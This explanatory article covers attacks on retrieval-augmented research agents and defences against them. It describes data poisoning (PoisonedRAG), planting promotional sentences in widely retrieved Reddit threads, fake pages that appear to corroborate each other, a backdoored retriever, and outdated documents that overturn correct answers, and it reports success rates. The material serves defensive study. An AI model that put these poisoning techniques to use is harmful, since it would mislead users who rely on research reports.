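# Defending retrieval-augmented language model agents against poisoned, outdated and falsely cited sources

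## How a retrieval-augmented agent comes to believe what it reads

A retrieval-augmented agent is a language model that searches for documents, often over several rounds, and answers from what it finds. A language model on its own can use only what it learned in training, so it has no information about later events and sometimes makes up an answer when it has little information on a subject. Engineers therefore connect it to a document store or a search engine, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The simplest version searches once per question. The "deep research" products of OpenAI, Google and Perplexity can visit hundreds of pages within minutes and write a report with citations (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Security of Deep Research Agents*).

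A retrieval-augmented agent reads pages that its user will never open, so anyone who can put text in front of the agent can influence what the user takes for research. A poisoned source is a page or passage written or edited to lead a system that reads it to a false conclusion. It does not need to contain instructions, since an ordinary statement can be enough. Some damage occurs without an attacker. An outdated page or a confident tone can mislead, and an agent can cite a court ruling that does not exist.

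### One question, four stages

Suppose a user asks an agent which household water filters remove lead. Luo and colleagues divide the agent's work into retrieving sources, planning, integrating evidence, and writing the report.

In a system with its own document store, a model first turns the question and every stored passage into embeddings, which are vectors (long lists of numbers) arranged so that texts on similar subjects lie close together. The system scores each passage T against the question Q as s(Q, T) = sim(f(Q), g(T)), where f and g are the encoders for questions and passages and sim is usually the cosine or dot product of the two vectors. It keeps the k highest-scoring passages. A second model, called a re-ranker, may then reorder them. Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, treat re-ranking as a separate point at which a defence can be applied.

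The retrieval score does not measure truth. A page saying that a filter removes lead and a page saying that it does not may score about the same for a given question. On the open web, a commercial search engine ranks the pages, and the agent favors the same ones unless someone intervenes. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) reports that human testers noticed early versions of the company's research agent consistently chose content farms built for search engines over lower-ranked academic PDFs and personal blogs. Adding advice on source quality to the agent's prompts helped.

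Unlike one-shot RAG, an agent plans later searches based on what it has already read. For example, if the first page it reads about water filters mentions a certificate for lead removal, the agent may next search for filters that hold the certificate, a query the user never typed. If one manufacturer made up the certificate, that search will probably return the manufacturer's own products. In Anthropic's system, a lead agent draws up a plan and starts several subagents, which search in parallel, judge their results and refine their next queries. The lead agent then decides whether to continue.

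The agent then has a dozen pages, some of which disagree. Luo and colleagues report that most existing systems rely on the model's implicit sense of authority, consistency and timeliness to judge credibility. Some defences make part of this judgement explicit with natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one text entails, contradicts or is neutral to another. An NLI model can detect that "removes 99% of lead" contradicts "has no measurable effect on lead", but it cannot determine which is right. Agreement between pages doesn't prove a claim either, since three pages that agree may report three laboratory tests or copy the same press release.

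In the last step, producing the report, Anthropic's system hands the finished research to a separate citation agent, which goes through the documents and finds places for the citations. A citation added this way is meant to point to a passage that matches the claim, but it doesn't record what led the agent to make the claim. The passage may also fail to support the claim. Luo and colleagues cite a 2023 measurement of generative search engines in which the citations fully supported only about half of the sentences. A reader is also unlikely to check the one bad reference among several dozen good ones.

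### Why a search for hidden commands finds nothing

Most security work on agents that read the web concerns prompt injection, which OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) defines as instructions placed in external content to make a model do something its user did not ask for. Developers respond by separating instructions from data, whether by marking off retrieved text, training the model to obey only the developer and the user, or running a detector over incoming pages.

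Schlichtkrull (2025), in *Attacks by Content*, argues that an attacker can manipulate an agent without giving it instructions. He compares two notices on a website that sells airline tickets, both offering a ticket for £100. One includes an instruction to ignore competitors even if they are cheaper, and the other includes a promise to refund 90% of the price after three days. A detector can catch the command in the first notice. The second has no command to detect, and if the promise is honest, the ticket costs £10 and the agent should buy it. Whether the second notice is an attack depends on whether the site's owner pays the refund, which can't be determined from the wording.

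Defences against injection work poorly against false content because an agent that treated every retrieved word strictly as data would still have to draw conclusions from that data. Schlichtkrull calls persuadability a feature, since an agent that no document could persuade would be useless for research. The difficulty is knowing what to resist. Luo and colleagues reach the same view from the defence literature, describing the security of research agents as closer to a problem of credibility and evidence than to one of commands.

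In practice the two kinds of attack overlap. OpenAI reports that the most effective real injections increasingly resemble social engineering, and that for an input filter, catching them becomes the same problem as "detecting a lie or misinformation", often without the necessary context. OpenAI responds by limiting the consequences, for example by asking the user before the agent sends information to a third party. That is sensible when the harm is an action, but a wrong answer in a report involves no action to block.

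Schlichtkrull also measured how often models pass false documents on to users. He wrote sixty scenarios, drafted with a model and edited by hand, in which a research agent had found a misleading document on charity, finance, health, law, politics or useless products. He then asked 19 models, none newer than 2025, whether the document belonged in a summary for the user. Claude Sonnet 4 approved 61.7% of the documents, the lowest share. Three models, two from Cohere and one small Gemma, approved 98.3%. The models approved documents about fake charities almost every time. When he added a sentence refuting the document, the shares fell to between 3.3% and 76.7%. When he also added a warning about the source, no model approved more than 31.7%.

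The drop is large, but Schlichtkrull supplied the refutations himself, so the test shows that models can use a correct fact-check when they have one. Producing one is harder, and he puts the best automated fact-checking systems at 60–65% correct on real-world claims. The percentages also count only attacks, so a model that rejected every document, true or false, would have scored 0%, the best possible result. Llama 3.1 8B had the largest drop from a fact-check alone, from 78.3% to 3.3%, which Schlichtkrull connects with an earlier finding that Llama models are generally more cautious.

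### Who can tamper with what

How much an attack can achieve depends first on what the attacker controls. Luo and colleagues grade that control on a scale, and the four lowest levels are relevant to false content.

| Level | What the attacker controls | In the water-filter search | Studies, of 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | Nothing; there is no attacker | The agent cites a test report that does not exist | 1 |
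| C1 | Pages of their own | A manufacturer publishes a false comparison | 23 |
| C2 | Edits to other people's pages | Someone changes a forum answer or an encyclopedia entry | 3 |
| C3 | Slots in the search results | An advertisement or a compromised search tool inserts a page | 2 |

The higher levels cover malicious users, observers who watch the agent's queries, and attackers who control one of the agent's suppliers, such as a search service. No study in the survey examined the last group.

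A web page that costs almost nothing to publish can be enough to make an agent repeat a false claim. The Italian news site Punto Informatico's *ChatGPT e Gemini si bevono le bufale online, la dimostrazione* recounts how the BBC journalist Thomas Germain declared himself, on his own blog, the champion hot-dog eater among technology reporters, citing a 2026 championship that never took place. Within 24 hours ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews were repeating the claim, but Claude was not. The case makes such attacks look somewhat easier than they are, since presumably no other page on the web covered the subject, whereas a false claim about lead in drinking water would have to compete with other pages. A page can also mislead agents without being written to do so. Elliott (2026), in *How Google and AI Nearly Made a Seasoned Reporter Spiral*, describes a feedback loop between a real company's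 fictional website and unreliable AI search answers, which made him think he had missed something major in his own reporting.

An attacker at level C2 doesn't have to compete for rank, because they use someone else's page that already ranks well and has a good reputation. For example, a forum thread that agents already frequently retrieve needs no promotion, and a filter that distrusts new domains will let it through. Luo and colleagues conclude that the type of access matters more than the amount of planted material, yet two thirds of the studies assume that attackers have only their own pages.

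Level C3 needs watching for a different reason. Experimenters often place a false page directly among the search results so that every model sees the same evidence. Success rates from these tests apply only once the agent has the page, and don't account for the chance that it would never have found it.

### PoisonedRAG and its assumptions

Much of this field builds on an experiment in *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024). The attacker picks a question and a false answer, then adds a few passages to a RAG system's database, but cannot read the rest of the database or query the model. For the attack to work, each passage must rank among the top k for the chosen question (the retrieval condition) and make the model give the false answer when it has that passage as context (the generation condition).

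Adding five poisoned passages per question to a database of 2,681,468 clean texts from Wikipedia produced the intended false answer on 88% to 97% of the targeted questions, depending on which of eight models answered. These models were of the GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 generation. With Google's PaLM 2, passages that were both written to be retrieved and argued for the false answer succeeded 97% of the time. Success fell to 69% when the passages argued for the false answer but were not written to be retrieved, and to 3% when they were always retrieved but did not argue for any answer.

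The system retrieved five passages and the attacker had planted five, so the model had almost nothing else to read. The 97% success rate is therefore weak evidence of how a model weighs a false passage against several true ones. When the system retrieved fifty passages instead, the attack still succeeded 41% of the time in one test. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a later attack that plants only one text per question and still outperforms earlier attacks.

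Luo and colleagues name three assumptions of RAG poisoning that fail on the open web. The first is that the attacker knows the question, but an agent writes and keeps rewriting its own queries, so an outsider knows at most the topic. The second is that the attacker has access to the retriever, which scores documents. This objection applies to only part of PoisonedRAG, because its version without such access did about as well. Even in that version, though, the attacker wrote directly into the database, whereas a web page has to rank high enough in search to be retrieved. The third assumption is that retrieval happens only once. Further searches bring in true pages that dilute a false one, but a false page that shapes the agent's plan can also lead it to more false pages.

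Zou and colleagues had already tried their attack on a simple agent that searched in steps. The attack succeeded 52–72% of the time on three sets of questions, compared with 91–99% without the agent. That is some evidence for dilution, though the agent searched a fixed database for questions the attacker knew. The original assumptions better fit a company's internal document store, where an insider may well know what colleagues will ask.

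Attacks have expanded beyond questions known in advance faster than defences have. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts 64 attacks and 56 defences by whether they deal with a fixed target or an open-ended one, such as all future questions on a topic. Thirty-one of the attacks were open-ended, but only two of the defences were, and both chiefly protect private data from leaking.

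### What the numbers measure

Tests of defences often use three measures. The attack success rate is the share of attacked questions on which the system gives the attacker's answer. Clean accuracy is the share of correct answers when there is no attack, which a defence can lower. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless documents, citations or answers that a defence wrongly flags.

Take an invented test with 100 questions and five harmless documents for each, run once with a poisoned source added and once without.

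| | No filter | Mild filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's answer, under attack | 60 | 15 | 5 |
| Correct answer, under attack | 25 | 65 | 20 |
| No answer or another wrong one, under attack | 15 | 20 | 75 |
| Correct answer, no attack | 80 | 76 | 30 |
| Harmless documents removed, of 500 | 0 | 25 | 350 |

The strict filter has the lower attack success rate, 5% against 15%, mostly because it leaves the model with nothing to read. Its false-positive rate is 70%, it cuts clean accuracy from 80% to 30%, and under attack it yields fewer correct answers than no filter. A program that replied "I don't know" to everything would have an attack success rate of zero. Refusal may also be what the attacker wants, since Xu and colleagues list several attacks that plant documents to stop a system from answering legitimate questions.

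A low false-positive rate can mislead too, because poisoned documents are rare in most searches. Suppose one document in a thousand is poisoned, and a filter catches 90% of the poisoned documents but wrongly removes 5% of the rest. Out of 10,000 documents, it removes nine poisoned ones and about 500 harmless ones.

Xu and colleagues warn that success rates from different papers cannot be ranked against each other, because the attackers have different access, budgets and goals. Luo and colleagues, who ran their own test of four defences, ask that evaluations state what the attacker knows and controls, and that they report the quality of the research without an attack. They also distinguish between an agent reading or citing a poisoned page and changing its conclusion because of it, a difference that a single success rate can hide. Both groups find that the most common gap is the lack of tests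 against an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and changes the attack to suit it. Few published defences have faced one, so most of their success rates were measured against attackers who did not adapt.

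## Planted pages and false agreement between sources

A planted claim has to get past several points before it reaches a user. A search must return the page, the agent must take the claim into its notes, and the claim must still be there when the agent writes its answer. Let E be the event that the agent receives the planted text, and M the event that its report repeats the claim. Provided an agent never repeats a planted claim it hasn't received,

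Pr(M) = Pr(E) × Pr(M | E).

Tests that put a false page directly into the search results mainly measure whether the page changes the agent's answer once retrieved. Tests that edit a page and wait for the agent to find it also measure whether the agent retrieves it. Some published numbers look contradictory only because some measure retrieval and others measure the effect on the answer.

### One false page among thousands

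Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *The Synthetic Web*, had a model generate four fictional worlds, each with about twenty websites, holding thousands of linked articles. They made 43% of the sites unreliable, and they knew which statements were false because they had a record of the underlying facts. They removed any question that a strong model could answer without searching, which left 587. Each model attempted each question ten times with ordinary search and ten times under attack.

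In the attacked runs, the search tool placed one extra article at the top of the results for the agent's first query. The article made specific false claims, such as invented statistics, that contradicted the right answer. All the true articles remained available, and the agents could search and read almost without limit.

| Model | Correct, ordinary search | Correct, one false article on top | Tool calls per question, ordinary and attacked |
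|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% | 6.45 and 6.61 |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% | 3.88 and 4.23 |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% | 1.83 and 1.86 |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% | 1.14 and 1.13 |

Two smaller models, o4-mini and o1-mini, scored about zero in both conditions. They almost never called the search tool, so their scores don't measure the effect of false pages.

The agents seldom kept searching to find out which side of a contradiction was right, and GPT-5 averaged only 0.16 more calls under attack. Long searches could also fail. In one run, GPT-5 made 162 calls to assemble a timeline of regulations and still put the events in the wrong order. The models didn't become less confident under attack either. GPT-5's calibration error, roughly the average gap between its stated confidence and its share of correct answers, rose from 0.30 to 0.64. People who tried a small sample of questions from one of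 the worlds got 98% right with ordinary search and 93% under attack, so the questions were answerable.

Shah and Ozgur suggest that models anchor on the first result. But they tested only the top position, so they can't rule out that the same article would have done as much harm in seventh place. They also gave the models a plain prompt with no advice about checking sources, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier.

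Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, varied the position of false documents in the search results and found that it made little difference. They took 100 research tasks from a public benchmark, wrote a false conclusion for each, and generated documents arguing for it. They ran two open-source research agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each with three models: DeepSeek-V4 Pro, Qwen3.5-397B and Intern-S1-Pro. They counted a report only if it endorsed the false conclusion as its own. This happened in 66.2% of reports when the false documents were at the front of the results, 65.5% when they were spread through the list, and 64.5% when they were at the back. The order of the ten results an agent has already received therefore seems to matter little, at least in long reports, although rank on the open web still determines whether the agent sees a page at all.

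No report reached the false conclusion when there were no false documents. With one false document, 54.7% did. Adding more made little further difference, as the share was 61.0% with three and 58.3% with five.

Zhu and colleagues included a document in their set of 5,933 only if five models with search access had each classified it as misleading. Those five included all three models that later ran the research agents. Even so, more than half of the agents' reports adopted the misleading document's conclusion. The models could recognize these documents as false when asked to check them, but the research process didn't make them use that ability.

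Document style also had an effect, with documents styled as research papers succeeding in 61.0% of reports and those styled as social media posts in 37.5%. The standing of the institution named as the source made a smaller difference, with success rates of 61.0% for high standing and 46.2% for low. Standing mattered much more for Google's Gemini Deep Research, which adopted the false conclusion in 54% of reports when the source had high standing and 8% when it had low standing. The number of documents also mattered more for Gemini, which adopted the conclusion in 27% of reports with one document and 54% with three. However, Zhu and colleagues could not insert pages into Gemini's web search, so they supplied the documents through its interface for local sources. An agent may well treat supplied documents differently from pages it finds itself.

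A false page also does more harm when there are few other sources. *Poisoned Playbooks* (2026) tested AI agents that do security work and found that one plausible page can be enough to mislead an agent when other evidence is so sparse that the page makes up a disproportionate share of the total.

### A sentence added to a page the agent already trusts

An attacker can avoid having to get a new page into the search results by editing one that already appears there. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, found that research agents retrieve the same few pages even when their queries vary. They put 176 questions on 11 topics, such as restaurants, antivirus software and cancelling a cable subscription, to three open-source agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, all running on GPT-4o-mini. Pages that the public can write on, mostly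 Reddit threads, made up 17–23% of the URLs the agents retrieved. On at least ten of the 11 topics, each agent retrieved the same page of this kind for two or more questions.

An attacker therefore doesn't need to know what the user will ask or how the agent will phrase its searches. A single comment can affect answers across a whole topic if it is on a thread that the agent retrieves for many questions. The thread then becomes a laundered source, meaning that a false claim gains credibility from appearing on a trusted page or on several pages that seem independent. A reader who follows the agent's link will find the claim there, unlike in citation laundering, where the cited source doesn't support the answer.

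Zhang and colleagues simulated their attack, WARP, by intercepting search results on their way to the agent, without altering any real site. They picked the one public page that came up most often for a topic and, only when the agent retrieved it, added about 13 words to its search snippet to promote an invented product or business.

| Share of runs | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
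| Agent received the edited snippet | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
| Report cited the page | 60.6% | 55.2% | 34.4% |
| Report named the invented product | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |
| Report named it, among runs that received the snippet | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |

For Co-STORM, 0.606 × 0.506 gives the 30.7% in the third row. The paper's abstract gives 38–51% as the share of reports that cite the planted text, but that range comes from the last row of the table. Across all runs, 22–37% of reports named the product.

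The agents differed because they handle retrieved material differently. Co-STORM puts every snippet into its store of notes, so it always cited the edited page. OmniThink keeps only the passages closest in subject to the section it is writing. The topic also mattered. Every STORM report that received the snippet named an invented roadside-assistance service, while none named an invented cryptocurrency.

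This test assumes that the search engine picks the attacker's sentence to show, because a search snippet has room for only about 25 words. In a second test without that assumption, Zhang and colleagues gave the agents whole Reddit threads, with about 130 words planted at the very end of three pages per topic. The planted words made up at most 4% of the text the agents retrieved. Of the reports that had received them, 30–53% named the product, as did 18–31% of all reports. Those rates are still high for a comment at the bottom of a thread, though GPT-4o-mini is a small, old model and no moderator had the chance to delete the comment.

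The researchers counted citations in commercial products because running the attack on them would have polluted the real web. In Gemini Deep Research, 12.1% of citations went to pages the public can write on, compared with 0.4% in OpenAI Deep Research (three citations in 176 reports). The two products may therefore differ greatly in how exposed they are, although an agent can also use a page without citing it.

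People already do this outside the laboratory. 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* describes a booming industry in which brands post promotional material on the sites that AI tools cite most often. After a draft of the WARP paper became public, the moderators of a Reddit community on medical supplements realized they were a target and changed their rules. Zhang and colleagues then asked Co-STORM 460 questions about supplements, and 10% of its reports recommended a compound that doesn't exist. An encyclopedia can fail in the same way. One editor wrote hundreds of fake articles about Russian history for the Chinese Wikipedia, and they went unnoticed for more than a decade.

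Ignoring public pages altogether was the only defence Zhang and colleagues tried that stopped the attack. With that defence, Co-STORM used 10.2 sources per question instead of 12.5, and its quality score fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. They warn that the score is not very sensitive to the kind of source lost, so the answers may lose more first-hand experience than this small drop suggests. Software that flags unnatural text was counterproductive because the planted sentences were more fluent than genuine comments, so a filter would have removed the genuine ones.

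### One origin that looks like many

Agreement between sources is good evidence only if they are independent. Suppose there is an even chance that a water filter removes lead, and a laboratory is three times as likely to report that it does if it does than if it doesn't. Three independent laboratory reports that the filter works raise the odds to 27 to 1, but three pages copied from a single report raise them only to 3 to 1. Working out how many original sources a group of pages draws on is a task for relation gating, but agents do little of this unprompted.

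*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) describes two ways an attacker can manufacture agreement between sources. In the first, pages that appear to be of different kinds (an institution, a news site, a forum) all support a claim without mentioning one another. In the second, a compound attack, the pages also borrow authority and depend on each other's citations. The unlinked pages may be harder for a checker to catch, since there is no citation to trace back to a common origin.

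Planted pages can create false agreement even when they contradict each other. PPC Land's *What Ahrefs fake brand experiment actually proved about AI search* describes how Ahrefs, a search-marketing company, invented a luxury paperweight brand and published three fake accounts of it. The Reddit account said the brand had a workshop in Seattle with 11 artisans. Grok repeated a version with 37 artisans in Portland, and Microsoft Copilot blended all three accounts into confident answers. The assistants could have treated the conflicts between the accounts as a warning, but they glossed over them.

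In March 2026 a televised consumer-protection investigation did much the same with a nonexistent fitness tracker called Apollo-9, spreading fake expert reviews, rankings and testimonials across the web. Several chatbots then listed it among their top choices. Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, take that case as the starting point for a benchmark, HAE-GEO, which tests how much the appearance of agreement adds. It has 72,039 real web pages and 154 invented brands of goods such as sunscreen, power banks and baby food. Each brand has five fake pages, and the same claim about it comes in three versions:

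- a bare assertion, typically in a personal or community post
- the same assertion woven into a plausible guide, ranking or review
- apparent corroboration, with ratings, certificates, test reports and user feedback spread over several kinds of page

Every level uses the same number of fake pages, so any difference between levels comes from how the claim is presented. Ten agents each answered 120 questions in Chinese at every level. The table shows the share of runs in which an agent recommended the brand, even weakly, after seeing it. The last column shows the results when the third level was repeated with a warning in the agent's prompt.

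| Model | Bare assertion | Woven in | Apparent corroboration | Same, with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29.7% | 38.6% | 51.6% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | 47.6% | 46.8% | 42.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 37.5% | 32.3% | 35.9% | 18.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7% | 50.0% | 60.9% | 39.1% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 59.4% | 63.8% | 65.1% | 46.8% |
| MiniMax M3 | 43.8% | 37.7% | 40.3% | 38.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 26.6% | 45.2% | 31.7% | 23.4% |
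| Qwen3.6-35B | 59.7% | 59.3% | 69.4% | 60.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 53.1% | 67.7% | 64.5% | 48.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 35.9% | 37.7% | 43.8% | 37.5% |
| Average | 43.4% | 48.0% | 51.0% | 38.8% |

Apparent corroboration fooled eight of the ten agents more often than a bare assertion did, but the average rate rose by only about eight points. It had a larger effect on whether the agents recognized that the evidence was unverifiable or only seemed independent. A judge model, GPT-5.5, scored this recognition from 0 to 2, and the average score fell from 1.02 to 0.33. Most of this drop therefore didn't lead to extra recommendations. An agent can still leave out an unfamiliar brand for other reasons, but if it hasn't recognized the problem with the evidence, it doesn't warn the user.

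EchoNet, a benchmark by an independent developer, mixes fake pages with a real one. According to Daily News' *EchoNet Benchmark Tests 9 Open LLMs on Spotting Misinformation in Agentic Search*, nine open-weight models easily spotted an isolated lie, but their average accuracy fell by 22 points when several fake pages making the same false claim surrounded a real source. The summary gives neither the number of questions nor the results for each model, so the figure is rough. It also reports that fake pages never fooled GLM 5.2, yet the same model recommended invented brands in 50–61% of runs in HAE-GEO. The likely reason is that EchoNet's models could compare the fakes with a true source, and often with their own knowledge, whereas presumably no real page mentions a brand that Bi and colleagues made up.

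That may also explain why copies mattered in EchoNet but made almost no difference in Zhu and colleagues' experiment. In EchoNet, the extra pages outnumbered a reliable source that contradicted them. If the other documents in a research run don't directly address the false conclusion, nothing contradicts the first false document, and a second or third adds little. Neither experiment tested this explanation.

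Training may not help, since *EchoSpec* (2026) reports that agents trained to search by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, also follow paraphrased copies of a false claim. Its tests include copies of the true claim, worded so much like the false copies that a simple word-based classifier could barely tell them apart. The true copies are a useful control because an agent that distrusted every repeated claim would do well against the false copies but also reject the true ones.

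### True pages that answer a different question

A planted page can mislead without containing anything false. Suppose a user asks whether a filter jug removes lead, and the search returns an accurate page about the same company's under-sink model. A careless agent may give the answer for the under-sink model. In *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) created such cases deliberately. They rewrote benchmark questions so that the answers changed, then added documents with factual evidence for the rewritten questions to the collection the agent searched for the original ones. Across 12 model-benchmark pairings, accuracy fell by an average of 5.9 points and a maximum of 17.3, and in every pairing the agent sometimes gave the answer to the rewritten question.

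The drop is much smaller than the drops caused by false pages, but a fact-check can't prevent it, because every statement on the page would pass. The defence would have to compare the page with the exact question. The effect was stronger when the misleading evidence appeared late in the search.

### When more searching helps and when it doesn't

Timing had an even larger effect in the tests by Zhu and colleagues. When they introduced a false document before the research began, 40.5% of reports adopted its conclusion, compared with 44.2% when they introduced it midway through and 85.5% when they introduced it just before the agent wrote the report. Later searches bring in other material, which seems to displace or contradict an early false document. WebThinker, which breaks a task into narrow questions and compresses what it reads, adopted the false conclusion less often than DeerFlow when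 the document came before the research (27.7% against 53.3%), but not when it came just before writing (87.7% against 83.3%). Its early advantage looks more like the result of dilution by other material than of an ability to detect false documents, which should also have helped at the final stage.

Bi and colleagues directly compared the two ways of reading, using Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-27B. One version of each agent searched once, received the full text of the top pages and had to answer. The other could search repeatedly and choose what to open. Repeated searching reduced recommendations of fake brands for both models, with and without the warning in the prompt. It also reduced them on questions where both versions had seen the fake brand, so the benefit didn't come only from missing the planted pages. Repeated searching hardly improved the agents' ability to recognize what was wrong with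 the evidence.

Further searching dilutes a planted page only if it brings in other material. Luo and colleagues describe an attack called Breadcrumbing, in which someone who can insert entries into search results plants one for every query, so a long search does not dilute them as it would a single page. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) studies a more extreme case, in which the attacker has tampered with the retriever itself. While the attack was active, an ordinary document about Pavia Cathedral turned up in every round of searching for at least 99.8% of questions, nearly always in first place. The agents searched for about one round longer than usual, yet their scores fell by 22.5 to 30.1 points. On other questions the document appeared in fewer than 3% of runs, so routine testing could easily miss the problem.

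Further searching can also spread a false claim, as when the made-up lead certificate sends an agent to more of the same manufacturer's pages. Attackers deliberately exploit this in agenda seeding, where they plant pages that introduce an invented criterion for comparing products. False claims can also spread through an agent's notes. If Co-STORM cites a planted passage in just one turn of its internal discussion, that is enough for the passage to stay in its notes and reach the report.

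### Telling the agent to check

The simplest defence is to warn the agent. Bi and colleagues added a prompt telling it to be cautious about unfamiliar brands and promotional evidence, check important claims against independent sources, and watch for sources that only seem to agree. The prompt reduced the average share of fake recommendations from 43% to 29% when planted pages made bare assertions, and from 51% to 39% when they appeared to corroborate each other. The effect varied widely between models. On bare assertions, Kimi K3's share fell from 37.5% to 10.9%, while GPT-5.6 Sol's stayed at 33.3%.

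With the warning, the agents made 1.82 more tool calls per question and used 24.5% more tokens on average. Claude Opus 4.8 used 52% more tokens. When fake pages were present, the warning made all ten models' answers less useful, by up to 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 2. Without fake pages, usefulness changed by less than 0.1 in either direction, so for this kind of question the warning did little harm in ordinary use.

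Bi and colleagues also counted how often an agent looked up the brand and then read a new page from an honest source. At all three levels, this happened in about 2% of runs without the warning and 17% with it. Among the runs with the warning, they found just 23 in which an agent had first accepted a fake brand and then completed such a check, and in 17 of those it dropped the brand. They conclude that checking rarely leads an agent to correct itself, but their counts suggest that corrections were rare because few agents checked. The measure may partly explain why so few did, since a search for a brand that doesn't exist may turn up no new page to read.

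Without the warning, letting the models reason at length before answering also cut fake recommendations, from 47.8% to 38.1% for Kimi K3 and from 50.3% to 34.2% for Qwen3.8-27B. *SafeSearch* (2025) found that weaker prompts, in the form of reminders, gave only limited protection. It tested search agents on 300 cases of unreliable results covering five kinds of risk, including misinformation.

Zhu and colleagues tested two defences on DeerFlow, where 60–76% of reports adopted the false conclusion without them, depending on the model. One was an instruction to treat everything retrieved as unverified until primary or independent sources confirmed it, which lowered the range to 37–57%. The other was a second agent that checked each claim in the finished report with its own searches, which lowered it to 20–58%. With both defences, the range was 15–62%. These figures don't measure how much correct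 material the checks removed.

Combining the two defences worked best for DeepSeek-V4 Pro and Qwen3.5-397B. With Intern-S1-Pro, however, 62% of reports still adopted the false conclusion with both defences in place, slightly more than with either alone. Zhu and colleagues point out that the second agent searched the same poisoned results as the first, so it could find the false document again and accept it as confirmation.

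## Outdated pages that conflict with current ones

An agent can also reach a false conclusion from a page that was true when its author wrote it. Suppose a laboratory certifies a water filter for lead removal in 2023, then withdraws the certificate in 2025 after the manufacturer changes the cartridge. The 2023 announcement is still online, comes from the right institution, and has two years of links from shops, so it may well rank above the short withdrawal notice. It is now a stale document, meaning a genuine one whose content was once correct but no longer applies. A check for planted pages or copied claims would not flag it.

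Ordinary retrieval can't tell an outdated page from the current one, because it scores pages by similarity to the query and not by truth. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, 2026) gives the example of a company policy that changes only from "30 days" to "60 days".

### The date on a page and the period it covers

Sorting pages by date doesn't reliably resolve conflicts, because a page's publication date differs from the period in which its content applies. A customs notice published in May might take effect in July and stay in force until another notice replaces it four years later. The notice doesn't include that end date because nobody knew it at the time. A guide published last week may still repeat the rate from the old notice. That notice also remains the right source for some questions, such as what an importer owed two years ago.

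In *Time Present and Time Past*, Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026) asked nine models 3,050 questions about 644 Bangladeshi customs documents from 1969 to 2025, in which each version of a rule is correct for its own period. With the relevant documents in the prompt, GPT-5.2 had the best average score, 68.5%. Models scored up to 88.0% when a single document held the answer, but at most 75.3% when they had to work out which of several versions applied on a given date. When the question gave the date indirectly, as in "three years later", the best score was 68.0%. The documents mix Bangla and English and use two calendars, which may explain some of the extra difficulty with dates.

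### How often a stale document overturns a correct answer

In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) measured how often a model that learned the current answer in training abandons it after being given an outdated document. They collected 317 reversals, which are cases where official guidance changed: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. One reversal they describe is the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, which ended four decades of judicial deference to federal agencies. For each case, they prepared a question, the current and former answers, and evidence for each answer from an official source with a date.

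Let C be the set of questions that a model answers correctly without any document, and W the part of C that it no longer answers correctly after reading the outdated document. The first measure is the share of correct answers that the document overturns:

P = |W| / |C|.

GPT-5.5, for example, answered 83 medical questions correctly by itself. With one outdated document per question, it no longer answered 74 of them correctly, so P = 74/83, or 89%. P excludes questions that the model got wrong without the document, so it measures only the harm the document did.

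| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 74 of 83 (89%) | 12 of 46 (26%) | 2 of 18 (11%) | 2 of 15 (13%) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 58 of 64 (91%) | 26 of 75 (35%) | 7 of 42 (17%) | 21 of 51 (41%) |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 47 of 55 (85%) | 33 of 54 (61%) | 12 of 48 (25%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37 of 56 (66%) | 12 of 60 (20%) | 11 of 38 (29%) | 20 of 48 (42%) |
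| Qwen2.5-7B | 39 of 51 (76%) | 34 of 55 (62%) | 17 of 48 (35%) | 20 of 37 (54%) |

Larger models were not consistently safer, and good knowledge of medicine did not protect GPT-5.5. Its samples outside medicine are too small to give more than a rough idea.

These rates come from a demanding prompt, which presented the outdated document to the four open models as the most current documentation and told them to follow it over their prior knowledge. The GPT-5.5 test presumably used the same wording. The document was also only one dated sentence, and a full page might contain more hints about its age.

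Ahmed and colleagues therefore varied the label and the instruction separately on the medical questions. The table shows the share of correct answers overturned.

| Prompt | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral label, no instruction | 37% | 30% |
| "Most current" label, no instruction | 61% | 34% |
| Neutral label, told to follow the document | 75% | 66% |
| "Most current" label, told to follow the document | 76% | 66% |

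About a third of the answers changed under the neutral prompt, and the instruction roughly doubled that share. The paper concludes that the "most current" label doesn't cause the effect. That holds for Llama, but for Qwen the label alone raised the share from 37% to 61%. A search tool that presents its results as the latest information could therefore do some of the same damage as an explicit instruction.

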